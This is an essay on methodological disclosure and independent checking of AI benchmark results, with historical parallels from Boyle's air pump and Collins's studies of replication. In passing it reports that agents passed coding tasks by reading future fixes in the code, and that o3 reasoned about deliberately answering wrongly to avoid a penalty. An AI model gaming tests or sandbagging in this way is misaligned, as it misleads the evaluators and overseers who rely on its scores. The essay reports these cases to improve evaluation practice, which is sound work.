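# Methodological disclosure and independent checking of published AI evaluations

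## What an evaluation report claims and what it takes to check it

An AI evaluation tests an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards and produces a result, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes its test results in a system card (also called a model card or model report). Most of those results are first-party, meaning the company that built the system also tested it. A third-party evaluation comes from someone outside the company.

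Outsiders rarely see the tests take place, so they depend on methodological disclosure, which is what an evaluator publishes about its tasks, settings, scoring, exclusions, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. There is no settled way to disclose methods. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". People in the field also disagree about whether disclosure gives outsiders good reason to believe a result or mostly makes the result look rigorous.

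### One evaluation, step by step

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, is a useful example because several groups, including its makers, have since examined it in detail. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and AI companies have quoted scores on it when releasing models. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and a copy of the software from before the fix, and it writes a code change. Hidden tests then run on the changed code. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

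Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and 500 were kept for SWE-bench Verified. A reader cannot tell from this whether a model was trained on these problems. The projects and their fixes are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) showed that every leading model the company probed could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. Such exposure to test problems during training is called contamination, and it can raise a score without being detectable from the score alone.

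The next choice is the configuration, which includes the prompts, the tools, the compute allowed, and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. For an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through many steps, the configuration also includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. An evaluator can also try many settings on the same problems it will report results for, and keep the best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It advises evaluators to tune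 settings on one set of items, report results on another, and record the settings they discarded.

The next step is to run the harness, the software that gives the tasks to the model and scores its answers. Infrastructure trouble can keep it from completing every task, and for this reason OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models. Scores also depend on hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same model with the same harness and tasks gained 6 percentage points on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, when engineers lifted the limits on computing resources. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added about 1.5 points. An agent can also pass a task without solving it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list cases in which agents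 found the answer in later versions of the code they were supposed to repair, which the harness still records as a pass.

Even pass-or-fail tests can mark correct answers wrong. One SWE-bench Verified problem has hidden tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit focused on problems that models tend to fail, but the flawed problems it found alone make up 16% of the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. Without those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent could solve five times out of five,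 averaged over 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Selective reporting means publishing the results of some runs, tests or model versions and leaving out others. For example, a company may have tested several versions of a model, or given it several attempts at each problem, and published only some of the results. This can give a false overall impression even if every published figure is accurate, and a system card need not list the omitted runs.

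The last step is the conclusion drawn from the score. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of real software issues. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing where they came from. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that had already been merged. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on their ability.

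This gap is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In the benchmark GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim holds only if each link between these parts holds. Of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) expresses the same dependence as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with further assumptions A, and that without them a score describes performance on one dataset.

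In safety tests, an error that lowers the score can make a model look safer. A low score on a test of cyberattack skill is reassuring, but a missing tool, a crashed run or a refusal counted as a failure will also lower the score. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer questions wrongly because performing too well would be penalized.

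### Why 87 may not beat 83

Even a correctly run evaluation has sampling uncertainty, because the questions on a test are a small sample of those an evaluator could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 89%. Over many repeated samples, intervals calculated this way should contain the model's true success rate 95% of the time.

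The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The standard error here is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 0.038, so the interval runs from 75.6% to 90.4%. This formula relies on an approximation that works for large samples, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a model that answers every question correctly, it gives an interval of zero width, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score formula, which gives ISED's interval of 74% to 89%.

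Suppose a rival scores 87, with an interval from about 79% to 92%. The two models' intervals overlap heavily, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question gives a more sensitive test. The pattern most favourable to the rival is that it got right everything the first model did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. That is more often than the usual standard of one in twenty allows, so no pattern of answers with these two scores on the 100 questions could establish that the rival is better.

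Selective reporting can make this noise look like better performance. If five models, each with a true success rate of 83%, each answered a different set of 100 questions, the best score would be about 87% on average.

A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from which questions were sampled. It leaves out errors from contamination, bad answer keys and differences in hardware. For agent benchmarks, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. Readers often lack even the basic interval. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

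### Four questions about a report

A reader who wants to know whether to believe a published result has four things to find out:

- Did the evaluator run the test as described?
- Would the number return if someone ran it again?
- Does the test measure what the report claims?
- Did the evaluator leave other results out?

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of good answers to the others. For example, an evaluator can run a test exactly as described and get the same number every time, even if the test measures the wrong thing.

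Readers can learn about an evaluation from what its report discloses and from three kinds of check: reproduction, replication and audit. Reproduction is running the same evaluation again with the same materials to see whether the result is the same. Replication is testing the same claim with new materials or methods. A rerun can be either. An audit is a third-party assessment against a stated standard or claim, using non-public information. Some outside assessors do this as embedded evaluators, working inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff.

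| | Disclosure | Reproduction | Replication | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run as described? | Gives the description, without proof | Indirectly: a mismatch points to a problem somewhere | Hardly | Yes, if the auditor sees the logs or the run |
| Would the number return? | Supplies the recipe and the interval | Yes | Tests the claim, not the exact number | Only if the auditor reruns the test |
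| Measures what the report claims? | In part: readers can inspect tasks and scoring | No | Often the best evidence | If the auditor's brief and expertise extend to it |
| Other results left out? | On the evaluator's word | No | No, though a failure may raise suspicion | Yes, with complete records of the runs |

Reproduction is easy to overrate because it can repeat an evaluation's errors. Anyone who faithfully reran SWE-bench Verified would have rejected correct fixes for not using the name `get_annotation`, and so would have confirmed the published score. METR learned something new because it changed the method of judging.

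Omissions are the hardest thing to detect from outside. Preregistration helps because the evaluator writes down its plan before testing the model, and readers who can see both the plan and the report can compare them. Logs help show whether the run matched its description, since they record what the model received, did and produced. Kirgis and colleagues argue that companies should release logs by default, with restricted access where necessary. Some material still has to stay private. ISED, which otherwise favours openness, would withhold dangerous content, working methods of attack, and test questions that could leak into training data. For those parts, the public has to rely on someone with privileged access.

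### Justified trust and the dispute over detail

Trust in a result is justified when it rests on evidence that would probably be absent if the result were wrong. Readers can feel just as confident without such evidence. Suppose a system card gives the prompt, the temperature, the number of runs and a confidence interval for a score that contamination has inflated. These details would look the same if the score were sound, so they don't help readers detect the contamination. Now suppose an outside team writes new problems of the same kind and the model does equally well on them. Contamination would probably have caused a drop, so the lack of one is a reason to believe the original score.

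Supporters of fuller disclosure argue that this kind of checking cannot begin without it. An outsider who does not know the configuration cannot rerun a test or explain why a second score differs. ISED adds that more information lets other researchers find flaws, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that public benchmarks make results reproducible and independently verifiable. Some evidence suggests that scores on public benchmarks can be reproduced. On GPQA, a set of science questions, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own results and the scores that developers had reported for the leading models it tested.

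Sceptics reply that readers can accept a detailed report instead of checking it. The historian Steven Shapin's term "virtual witnessing" describes prose so detailed that readers feel they saw the experiment and need not repeat it. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) warns that correct method is only one part of rigour, and quotes an earlier critic on fields that use "the language of procedural adherence to project a sense of certainty". Checking is also expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of the benchmark suite HELM on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees and took 20,000 hours of processor time. Independent groups rerun public benchmarks, but the forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that people most often cite other numbers.

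The value of disclosure depends largely on whether anyone with the skill and money uses what evaluators disclose, and how soon. SWE-bench Verified's problems and tests were public, so users could report in 2025 that agents were able to read future fixes in the code's history. But its flawed tests were also public for eighteen months while companies quoted the scores, until OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem that it audited. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

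## How written reports of experiments came to be believed

Detailed accounts of method became a normal part of science in the seventeenth century, and historians have studied how they persuaded readers. The best-known case is the natural philosopher Robert Boyle, who published a long series of experiments on air in 1660. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, drew the idea of virtual witnessing from a close study of how Boyle wrote. Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, then examined Boyle's work alongside the objections of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who denied that such experiments could give certain knowledge. Boyle's readers were in much the same position as readers of a system card today, since most would never see the apparatus work.

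### A scarce and leaky machine

Robert Hooke and an instrument maker built Boyle's first air pump in 1658 and 1659. Its receiver, a glass globe of about 30 quarts, sat on a brass cylinder with a piston inside. The operator drew the piston down and opened a stopcock, which let air flow from the globe into the cylinder. He then closed the stopcock, removed a valve and pushed the piston up to force that air out of the machine. Each repetition took more force than the last. Air could leak back in at several points, and *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's book, lists Boyle's remedies. He put salad oil around the piston, a mixture of melted pitch and wood ash at the stopcock, and a paste of quicklime and cheese scrapings on cracks in the glass.

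Shapin puts the cost of an air pump at £25 or more, which was more than the yearly salary of Hooke, who ran the pump for the Royal Society, London's new scientific society. Christiaan Huygens's brother Constantijn gave up a plan to build one because of the expense. Shapin and Schaffer could trace at most seven pumps from the decade after the invention, and some of those are doubtful.

Boyle called one experiment the "principal fruit" he had expected from the machine. He filled a three-foot glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury, and the column in the tube settled at about 29 inches. Philosophers had known this effect since 1644 but disagreed about what held the mercury up. Boyle lowered the apparatus into the receiver and began pumping out the air. If the pressure of the surrounding air supported the column, removing the air should make it fall, and it did.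 After about a quarter of an hour, it stopped falling an inch above the dish. Boyle attributed the last inch to leakage.

### Three ways to find more witnesses

Boyle did not think one person's report could establish a fact. He compared establishing a fact to a murder trial, where two equally credible witnesses could convict a man but one could not. He therefore needed more witnesses than could gather around an air pump, and Shapin describes three ways he tried to get them.

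The most direct way to make a report believable was to perform the experiment in front of witnesses. The Royal Society had Boyle's air pump brought to its meeting rooms, and Hooke drew up a procedure for those present to sign the record. When a result was especially important, Boyle named his witnesses and gave their qualifications. For the mercury experiment, he named the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren.

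Boyle also wanted readers to repeat the experiments. He wrote his 1660 book as a letter to a nephew and said that he had included enough detail for him to repeat the trials "without mistake". But in a sequel written in 1668, Boyle admitted that in five or six years he had heard of only "one or two engines" that others had got to work, and of one or two new experiments by their owners. By 1680 he no longer expected much repetition. He explained that he had recorded minute details because probably nobody, himself included, would ever go back to many of these experiments, and he warned that anyone who tried to repeat them would "find it no easy task".

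Virtual witnessing, the third way that Shapin describes, was for the remaining readers, who would neither attend an experiment nor repeat one. Boyle worked at it deliberately. He apologised for being "somewhat prolix" and said that the detail would keep readers from distrusting new and surprising results. He wrote very long sentences so that everything that belonged together would reach the reader at once. He paid for engravings of one particular pump, with shadows and cut-away parts, where a simple diagram would have explained the principle. Another engraving showed a mouse lying dead in the receiver.

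Boyle also reported what went wrong. He told readers when the pump leaked, and he described a trial in which two smooth marble discs, stuck together, did not separate in the emptied receiver, though he had expected them to. He described what he had seen with confidence but used "perhaps" and "it seems" when he offered explanations, and he left a visible gap on the page between the observations and the explanations.

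Some of these devices should have reassured readers more than others. Naming Wallis, Ward and Wren exposed Boyle to contradiction, because a suspicious reader could ask them. Reporting failures gave critics material to use against him, and Hobbes used it. Length and vivid pictures are weaker evidence, because a writer can supply both for an experiment that never took place. Boyle himself suspected that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal had described certain underwater trials as if they had happened without ever carrying them out. He noticed that Pascal never expressly said he had tried them.

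Even an honest and very long report leaves things out. Shapin argues that no report can note every circumstance that might affect an experiment, so a writer has to decide which ones matter. Boyle's account of the mercury experiment does not record how many strokes of the pump it took, and his attempt to measure the level after each stroke failed when the mercury sank below his paper scale. *Robert Boyle's landmark book of 1660* (2005), an article in a physiology journal, says that the exact design of the piston, a critical part of the machine, is still unclear despite the detailed description.

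### Huygens's water and Hobbes's objections

Huygens, a Dutch mathematician and physicist, had his own air pump in The Hague by 1661 and tried the experiment with a four-foot column of water. The water fell, as Boyle had said it would. Then Huygens removed the dissolved air by leaving the water overnight in the emptied receiver, and tried again. This time the column stayed up however long he pumped. If air pressure was all that held up such a column, it should have fallen.

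Huygens and Boyle could not settle the matter by letter. Huygens thought that his pump was better than Boyle's and that only a good pump would show the effect. Boyle replied that he did not question Huygens's reasoning, "but only the staunchness of his pump", meaning how well it kept air out. The English did not accept the result for more than eighteen months, until Huygens came to London and helped produce it there. The Royal Society's one-page manuscript, *An experiment of Christian Huygens 'touching the Suspension of Water'*, is dated 8 July 1663. Boyle then granted that the trial had succeeded but pointed out that nobody had a gauge to show how much air remained in the receiver, and that there might still be enough to hold up three or four feet of water.

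Nauenberg, a modern physicist, has since repeated both versions. In *Solution to the Long Standing Puzzle of Huygens' "Anomalous Suspension"*, he argues that Boyle's guess was right. As the pressure drops, air dissolved in ordinary water bubbles out, collects at the top of the tube and pushes the column down. Without that push, a four-foot column stays up as long as the receiver holds about 15% of normal air pressure, and Nauenberg thinks the early pumps left at least that much. But in Boyle's mercury experiment, the pump left an inch of mercury out of 29, or only about 3% of normal pressure, so the explanation requires the pumps in the disputed trials to have worked much worse. Other historians have attributed the effect to water clinging to the glass, which Nauenberg rejects.

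Boyle described the bubbles in his 1660 book, including how they broke at the top of the water and left air there. The detail that Nauenberg considers decisive was therefore in print before the dispute began, but it did not settle the matter. Readers also needed to know that the detail was important, and they needed a pressure measurement that nobody had taken.

Boyle also chose not to tell readers about Huygens's result. According to Shapin, he never mentioned it in his published work, even in the sequel where he complained of how few people had repeated his experiments. Shapin says that Boyle was "not being entirely straightforward" there. Readers could take Boyle's candour about leaks as a sign that he reported everything inconvenient, but they could not see this omission, just as readers of a system card cannot see an unreported run.

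Hobbes attacked the programme from outside. He asked whether anyone who wished could come to see the experiments and give an opinion, and answered that the Royal Society's meeting place "is not public". The Society did control who came in, and it did not treat all testimony as equal. Hobbes also disputed what the experiments showed, arguing that the receiver was always full because air contained a finer part that could pass through any seal. Boyle answered that Hobbes had disputed only his explanations, not the facts he reported. Boyle then redesigned the pump and looked for effects of such a finer substance.

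Boyle's answer defends the observation, but Hobbes's second objection shows a limit to what witnesses can confirm. By watching mercury fall, a hundred people can confirm that it fell, but not that air pressure is the reason. The same limit applies to anyone who watches an AI evaluation.

### Whose word counted

In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Shapin returned to the subject and asked why people took Boyle's word at all. As Wintroub (2019) sets out the argument in *The pharmakon of 'If'*, English society treated a gentleman as a reliable witness because his wealth made him independent, with no master to please and no need to lie for money. Calling him a liar was among the gravest insults. By the same reasoning, women and working people were considered dependent on others and therefore unreliable. The reports mostly leave out the technicians who did much of the work on the experiments.

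This prejudice is partly sensible, because a witness with nothing to gain deserves more belief than one with a stake in the result. But rank was a poor guide to who had a stake, since even Boyle had his own explanation of the air to defend. Wintroub adds that the signs of rank could mislead. Courtesy books taught readers how to speak and behave like gentlemen, and writers of the time worried about impostors who had learned to do so. A style of reporting has the same weakness, because once readers reward long, modest and candid-sounding reports, people with poor results can learn to write them.

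Shapin's work has drawn heavy criticism. In an angry exchange in the history journal *Isis*, he was accused of breaking the rules of the historian's craft. More recently, critics have held books like his partly responsible for a climate in which one truth seems as good as another. Wintroub replies that these critics confuse describing how people come to believe things with causing them to stop. John Heilbron doubted that national politics shaped the Royal Society as strongly as *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* suggests, and he criticized the book's lack of comparison with the rest of Europe. Noel Malcolm argued that Hobbes's rejection of the vacuum had no political purpose, and Frank Horstmann alleged misquotation and a faulty translation. These objections weaken the chapters on Hobbes most. Lawrence Principe also challenged the book's picture of Boyle, but its account of how Boyle reported experiments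 rests on long quotations from his own books, which anyone can look up.

Shapin and Schaffer chose to "play the stranger", which meant refusing to explain Boyle's success by saying that he was right. This let them see how much work it took to win agreement, work that earlier historians had passed over as obvious. But this approach cannot show whether Boyle deserved that agreement, and Nauenberg had to use a pump to address that question. A single famous controversy also cannot show how often detailed reports misled people, because historians chose it for its interest and not as a typical case.

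### What written methods leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied a modern version of Boyle's trouble with replication. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had built the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed their members. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and articles on the design were available. Several people he interviewed had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had got it working. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

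Part of the reason was secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some British laboratories, which competed for grants and prestige, answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

Other gaps existed because the builders themselves did not know what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a British group found impossible. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. In his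 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins adds that no one succeeded if their informant was a "middle man" who had not built a laser himself.

Collins calls what the visitors learned tacit knowledge, meaning abilities that people pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words. He studied a single device in its early years and did not claim that it was impossible to build one from published descriptions. But more detail did not obviously solve the problem. One later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors.

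Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, shows how a published detail can fail to help other laboratories reproduce a result. Physicists wanted to know the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals, which is higher the more slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. A Moscow group had reported values up to 4 × 10⁸. For about twenty years no laboratory outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western physicists came to doubt the Russian figures. Collins followed a group at Glasgow University that measured a Q above 10⁸ in June 1999, after an exchange of visits with Moscow.

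To take the measurement, the experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and watches the vibration fade. Friction between thread and crystal wastes energy and gives a falsely low result, so the thread needs a little grease. The Moscow group had explained this in a 1985 book, and had even suggested pork fat, but could not convey in writing how much grease to use. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the amount by watching a Russian visitor, who sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. They also learned from him to keep adjusting the set-up for days before believing a value, whereas before his visit they had tended to accept one after several runs agreed.

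The Glasgow group came to trust the Moscow results well before they could repeat them. They once failed for three weeks with a crystal that the Russians had described as good, and then the Russians told them it was not so good after all. Collins remarks that people would take this almost as disproof in research on the paranormal. He concludes that trust leads to replication as well as resulting from it, because a group that doubts a result will stop trying too soon.

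The Glasgow physicists had better grounds for this kind of trust than personal liking, although it could easily sustain belief in a false result. When the visitor said that a change would make the measurement worse, they made the change and the measurement got worse. Errors in this experiment also tend to push the value down, so their own low readings were weak evidence against the high ones. Later, a member of the group repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American crystal, without any Russians present.

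Collins suggests an easy improvement to scientific papers: reporting how hard the result was to get. Authors could say how many months and runs it took the first time, how many runs a new sample usually needs now, and how much that number varies. AI evaluators could likewise report failed runs and discarded settings. They have a large advantage over Boyle and the laser builders because they can share an exact copy of their software, but they can still fail to realise which circumstances matter. The memory limits that shifted scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 belonged to the machines the tests ran on, so an exact copy of the tasks and the harness would not have included them.

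### When a repeat fails, who made the mistake?

Someone who builds a laser knows it works when it produces a beam. In other experiments, people disagree about what the correct outcome is. Around 1970, for example, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other groups built detectors and reported negative results.

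Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, restates a problem he drew from this case, which he called the experimenter's regress. To find out whether the waves are there, physicists need a good detector. Because running a detector takes tacit skill, the only reliable sign of a good one is that it gives the right result. But physicists do not yet know whether the right result is "waves" or "no waves". A failed replication therefore does not show by itself whether the original claim was false or the second team made a mistake. Weber could say that his critics had built poor detectors, and they could say that he had misread noise. In Collins's account, the negative results alone were not enough to defeat Weber's claim. Certain scientists also worked hard to build agreement on which experiments were competent.

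The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, rejects this picture. His main answer is calibration, in which experimenters feed the apparatus a known signal and check that it responds correctly before they look for an unknown one. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes the disagreement as about what breaks the circle. Franklin says calibration can validate a result independently of how anyone interprets it, whereas Collins says an agreement from outside the experiment ends the circle.

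Collins published a reply to Franklin in 1994. The core of his case, according to notes on one of his books at Cardiff University, is that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept calibration with electrostatic pulses. Calibration works only if the artificial pulse affects the detector as a real gravitational wave would, and a determined defender can deny that. This is logically correct, but a scientist who rejects a calibration has to say why the known signal is a bad stand-in, and other people can then test that reason. Calibration therefore makes some positions much harder to defend, even if it never forces anyone to give in.

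Trevor Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a tension in Collins's work between his realism about tacit knowledge and the constructivism of his other best-known ideas. The sapphire study illustrates this tension. Saying that Glasgow failed for lack of skill assumes that the high Q was there to be measured, but under the experimenter's regress nobody may assume this while the result is in dispute.

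Collins has since narrowed his claim. He writes that his early work aimed to show that the physical world was a social construct, but that by 1981 he had concluded that nobody could prove this. He could show that data do not settle a question in the short term while some scientists are ready to argue. In September 2015, two far more sensitive detectors with four-kilometre arms recorded a signal that physicists accepted as a gravitational wave. Collins had followed the field for over forty years and watched about half a dozen earlier claims fail. He says he was convinced within a few days that this was "the real thing", but as a sociologist he still declines to use the wave's reality to explain why people believed in it.

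The same physicists had tested themselves twice before 2015 by having fake signals secretly added to their data. Collins stresses that even then they had to argue their way to an agreed analysis. But in such a test, unlike in Weber's dispute, someone knows the right answer and can compare it with the team's conclusion. When an outsider reruns an AI benchmark and gets a lower score than the developer, the same question arises of who erred, and both sides can check their set-ups against a test case with a known answer.

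### Fixed rules and audits as substitutes for trust

Boyle's readers relied on his standing and Glasgow's physicists on getting to know a colleague, but neither is much use to strangers who suspect one another. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials and professionals turned to numbers and fixed rules largely because of such suspicion. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When rival agencies and business interests challenged its decisions, the Corps responded with ever stricter rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, had more freedom to rely on judgement.

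Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", according to the summary of his book in *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018). A fixed rule makes it harder for an official to favour a friend and lets an outsider check the arithmetic, but it does not make the number a good measure. Someone still has to decide which benefits of a dam to count, or which tasks go into a benchmark, and the finished figure does not show that choice. If Porter is right, the demand for exact scores and standard procedures reflects distrust of experts more than it reflects their ability to measure.

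Passi and Jackson describe how staff at a large American e-commerce and media company decided whether to trust a model, which one of them studied while working there for six months as a data scientist. The staff could question each other every day, and they relied on judgement as well as performance figures. Data scientists reproduced models and results to check them, and they negotiated with managers and other specialists over what counted as good enough. Outsiders cannot join such discussions, and Passi and Jackson note that closed data and fragile methods make virtual witnessing difficult and sometimes impossible.

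The accounting scholar Michael Power studied what happens when people hire someone to check. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors seldom have the time or expertise to examine the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has procedures for controlling it and whether staff have filled in the records. Organisations learn to produce what auditors can check. In some, the paperwork has little effect on the real work, while in others people change the work to suit the audit. When an audit misses a disaster, people usually call for more and better auditing, so failures do little to weaken faith in the practice.

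A defender of audit can answer that checking a control system is often sensible. An auditor who confirms that a laboratory logs every run, and that nobody can delete the logs, has learned something useful without repeating any experiments. An organisation that expects an inspection may also take more care. Power's book does not rule this out, since it argues mainly from British examples and does not measure how often audits fail. Judging whether audits work requires cases in which someone later found out, by other means, what the auditor had missed. The certificates are not enough, because a thorough audit and a superficial one can end in the same wording.

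## When a detailed report is a reason to believe the result

Boyle hoped that detail would keep readers from distrusting him. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a belief, gives a way to work out how far it should. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a result is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the result is right ÷ probability of the evidence if it is wrong)

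The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio, and a report supports a result only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) calls evidence neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. Neutral evidence should not change any reader's belief, however impressive it looks.

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 80% on a benchmark, and a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a sound test would give about that score, which is odds of 1. The company then publishes a detailed report. Careful evaluators usually write such reports, but careless ones often do too, so suppose the probability of a detailed report is 0.9 if the result is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. The report then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the reader's confidence to 60%. An outside team reruns the test and gets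 the same score. If the probability of that is 0.8 for a right result and 0.1 for a wrong one, the rerun multiplies the odds by 8, which brings them to 12, or about 92%. If the rerun had disagreed, it would have multiplied the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, and the reader's confidence would have dropped to 25%.

These figures are invented, but they show that the 0.6 matters much more than the 0.9. If every right result came with a detailed report, the report would still only raise the odds to 1.67. If only a tenth of wrong results came with a detailed report, it would raise them to 9. The value of detail therefore depends on how hard it is to supply for a wrong result, which varies by claim. Complete logs are strong evidence that a test took place, because they are hard to produce for a test that nobody ran, but they are little evidence that the test measures the right thing.

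### A rerun that repeats the mistake

Multiplying 1.5 by 8 assumes that the report and the rerun are independent evidence. That is, if the result is right, the rerun must be equally likely to agree with it whether or not there is a detailed report, and the same must hold if the result is wrong. This assumption can fail if the outside team copies its settings from the report, because a more detailed report makes a mistake easier to copy.

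The figure of 0.1 also assumes that the rerun would usually avoid the original's error. Suppose the score is wrong because of a faulty answer key, and the outside team uses the same key. The rerun would then agree with the original about as often as if the score were right, with probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, so agreement leaves the odds at 1.5.

A reader usually doesn't know whether a rerun would share the original's error. If a fifth of wrong results come from an error the rerun would share, the rerun will agree with a wrong result with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.24, and agreement raises the odds that the result is right only to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If half do, the odds rise to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. More reruns of the same kind soon stop helping, because they can rule out only the errors they don't share. In the second case, no number of agreeing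 reruns can raise the odds above 3 to 1. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) makes a similar point about the news in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, where she says that reading extra copies of a newspaper does not make a story more credible.

The shared error can come from the model itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify using a benchmark score to infer performance on new questions of the same kind: the questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Some dependence between the model and the questions does not invalidate the inference, but it can make the margin of error much wider. Writing new questions can remove this dependence, but rerunning the same ones cannot.

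### Why silence might count as bad news

In 1981 Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, published versions of an argument that sellers will disclose even their bad results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers will assume the worst that his words allow, he does best to state the true number. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again.

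The same reasoning would apply to companies that test their models' safeguards. Suppose the safeguards block 90%, 60% or 30% of attacks, and each figure is equally common. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 60%, so the companies at 90% would publish. The average among the silent companies would then be 45%, so those at 60% would publish too. Only the companies at 30% would stay silent, and readers would know that silence meant 30%. Economists call this unravelling because companies leave the silent group one tier at a time, starting with those that have the best results.

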